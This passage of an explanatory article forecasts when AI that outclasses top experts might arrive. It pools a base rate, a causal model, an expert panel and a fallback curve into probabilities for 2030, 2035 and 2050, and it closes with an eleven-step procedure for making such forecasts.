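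The panel's AGI milestone has to be converted to TED-AI, which takes two adjustments in opposite directions. The curve should move earlier if panelists agree that AGI exists only some time after it arrives. It should move later because their AGI is easier to reach than TED-AI, since it only has to beat strong professionals at most of their tasks. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, guesses that once AI can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs, it will take a median of four more years to clearly outclass the greatest human geniuses in nearly every field. TED-AI is somewhere in between, so perhaps two years after the panel's AGI. If panelists also take two years to agree, the adjustments cancel, and the example leaves the curve where it is. Moving it two years earlier would raise the 2035 figure from 12% to 17%, and moving it two years later would lower it to 8%.

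The panel also forecast what will actually happen, including any slowdown. Nobody knows how much its members allowed for one, so the example uses their figures uncorrected, though they are probably slightly too low.

**Model error.** The weights on the base rate and the panel already allow for the causal model being wrong, but all three inputs could be badly wrong. The example gives this possibility 10% of the weight and a deliberately wide curve, with 20% by 2030, 40% by 2035 and 65% by 2050. These figures roughly follow Ord's forecast. His milestone is TAI, which may come later than TED-AI, but a more precise conversion isn't worthwhile for a curve with only 10% of the weight.

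| Input | Published milestone | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Davidson's AGI | 1% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Causal model | TED-AI | 71% | 84% | 94% |
| Panel | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| Fallback | TAI | 20% | 40% | 65% |

The inputs rest on assumptions that can't all be right, so the example uses a linear pool. Each sum below shows the weighted contributions, in percentage points, of the base rate, the causal model, the panel and the fallback, in that order.

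| Weights | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly base rate (50/20/20/10) | 0.5 + 14.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 17% | 1.2 + 16.8 + 2.4 + 4.0 = 24% | 3.1 + 18.8 + 8.0 + 6.5 = 36% |
| Equal (30/30/30/10) | 0.3 + 21.3 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 25% | 0.7 + 25.2 + 3.6 + 4.0 = 34% | 1.8 + 28.2 + 12.0 + 6.5 = 49% |
| Mostly causal model (10/60/20/10) | 0.1 + 42.6 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 45% | 0.2 + 50.4 + 2.4 + 4.0 = 57% | 0.6 + 56.4 + 8.0 + 6.5 = 72% |

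The median is in the early 2030s if you mostly trust the causal model and just after 2050 with equal weights. If you mostly trust the base rate, the median is much later and may not exist at all.

### Reading the result

The causal model supplies between 82% and 94% of the 2030 probability. You can nearly reproduce the 2030 column by multiplying the causal model's weight by 71% and adding three percentage points. Someone who wants a good forecast for 2030 should therefore spend most of their time deciding how much to trust that model.

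With equal weights, the combined forecast gives a 51% chance that TED-AI arrives after 2050 or never. The base rate contributes 28 percentage points of that, the panel 18, and the other two inputs about five together. When the causal model gets most of the weight, the chance falls to 28%, and the panel becomes the largest contributor.

Which end of the November range you start from makes little difference. With equal weights, starting from 35% by the end of 2027 gives 22% by 2030, and starting from 65% gives 27%. Ignoring the November update and using Kokotajlo's older curve gives 18%. Raising the causal model's weight from 20% to 60% changes the 2030 figure by 28 points. The pooling method also matters a lot, since averaging the log odds with equal weights would give only 9%.

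One good reason not to give the causal model all the weight is that the November update leans on METR's heavily redacted report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

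The panel's near-term figures also look weak. In April and May, its median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. METR had already measured 3.1 hours, and reaching eight would take about 1.4 doublings, or under six months at one doubling every four months. The panel's 3% for 2030 is therefore probably too low, but tripling it would add only about two points to an equally weighted forecast.

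The base rate raises a different problem. Giving it a weight of 50% in a linear pool means an even chance that the right forecast is one that ignores what AI can do, which is hard to believe in December 2026. A useful check on a pool's weights is the strength of evidence they imply, because a forecast is only as plausible as the evidence it requires. For arrival by 2035, going from 2.4% to the equal-weight pool's 34% requires evidence about 21 times as likely if TED-AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The factor is 13 for the pool that mostly trusts the base rate and 54 for the one that mostly trusts the causal model.

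If you want to give the causal model more weight for near dates than for distant ones, you can't simply take the first number from the bottom row of the table and the last from the top row. That would give 45% by 2030 and 36% by 2050, and a cumulative probability can't fall. Apply the changing weights to the chance of arrival within each period, given that TED-AI hasn't arrived before it:

- For 2027–2030, the weights that favor the causal model give 45%.
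- For 2031–2035, equal weights give a 12% chance of arrival if TED-AI hasn't come by then, which brings the total to 52%.
- For 2036–2050, the weights that favor the base rate give 16% on the same basis, which brings the total to 59%.

This forecast has a median of about 2034 and still leaves a 41% chance of no TED-AI by 2050.

TAI requires AI to change the world, so none of these figures is a forecast of TAI. Alexander estimates a median gap of ten years between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. If a similar gap follows TED-AI and doesn't depend on when TED-AI arrives, the equal-weight figure of 34% by 2035 implies at least a 17% chance of widespread automation by 2045. Snodin instead accounted for the difference between capability and transformation by giving a 57% chance that the transformation would never come. Modeling a delay seems better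 because it lets the probability of TAI keep rising after the capability exists.

### A procedure to follow

1. **Define the question.** Write down the milestone, the condition and the dates, precisely enough that somebody else could later say whether you were right.

2. **List your inputs.** For each one, note its milestone, its condition, when its author made it, and whether it is a base rate, a causal model or someone's opinion. Treat sources that largely copy one another as one source.

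3. **Write down your expectations before you calculate anything.** Record your gut probability for each date, the weight you will give each input with a sentence explaining why, and the factors your inputs leave out, with a direction and a rough size for each. Also record how much weight your gut feeling will get, even if it is zero. Snodin's memory of his earlier medians is the only reason we know how far his 40 hours moved him.

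4. **Convert the inputs.** Adjust each one to your milestone and condition, and fill in missing dates. Keep the published number next to the converted one, so that you can see how much of the input is your own work.

5. **Pool the curves.** Use a linear pool for rival models, and reserve some weight for the possibility that all of them are wrong. Only then look at the total.

6. **Check that the result is coherent.** The curve should never fall, and a harder milestone should never come before an easier one that it includes. Even careful forecasters slip here. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), December 2028, was a month later than the median for TED-AI.

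7. **Change one thing at a time.** Rerun the calculation with other weights, with the most influential input at both ends of its range, and without each input in turn. Report the range along with the central figure.

8. **Compare the result with what you wrote in step 3.** If you now want to change it, look for an error in an input first. If you find none, leave the weights alone, or add a correction that you label as intuition.

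9. **Put a slowdown back in if you need to.** Someone planning a career needs a forecast of what will actually happen, so estimate the chance of a slowdown separately for fast and slow progress.

10. **Test your plans against both ends of the curve.** Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, and also bad if it fails when things take longer.

11. **Write down what would change your mind.** For each input, note what it implies you will see in the next year, such as an AI system's time horizon or the speed-up that AI companies report. When the year is over, use those predictions to revise the weights, and save the old forecast so that you can score it.
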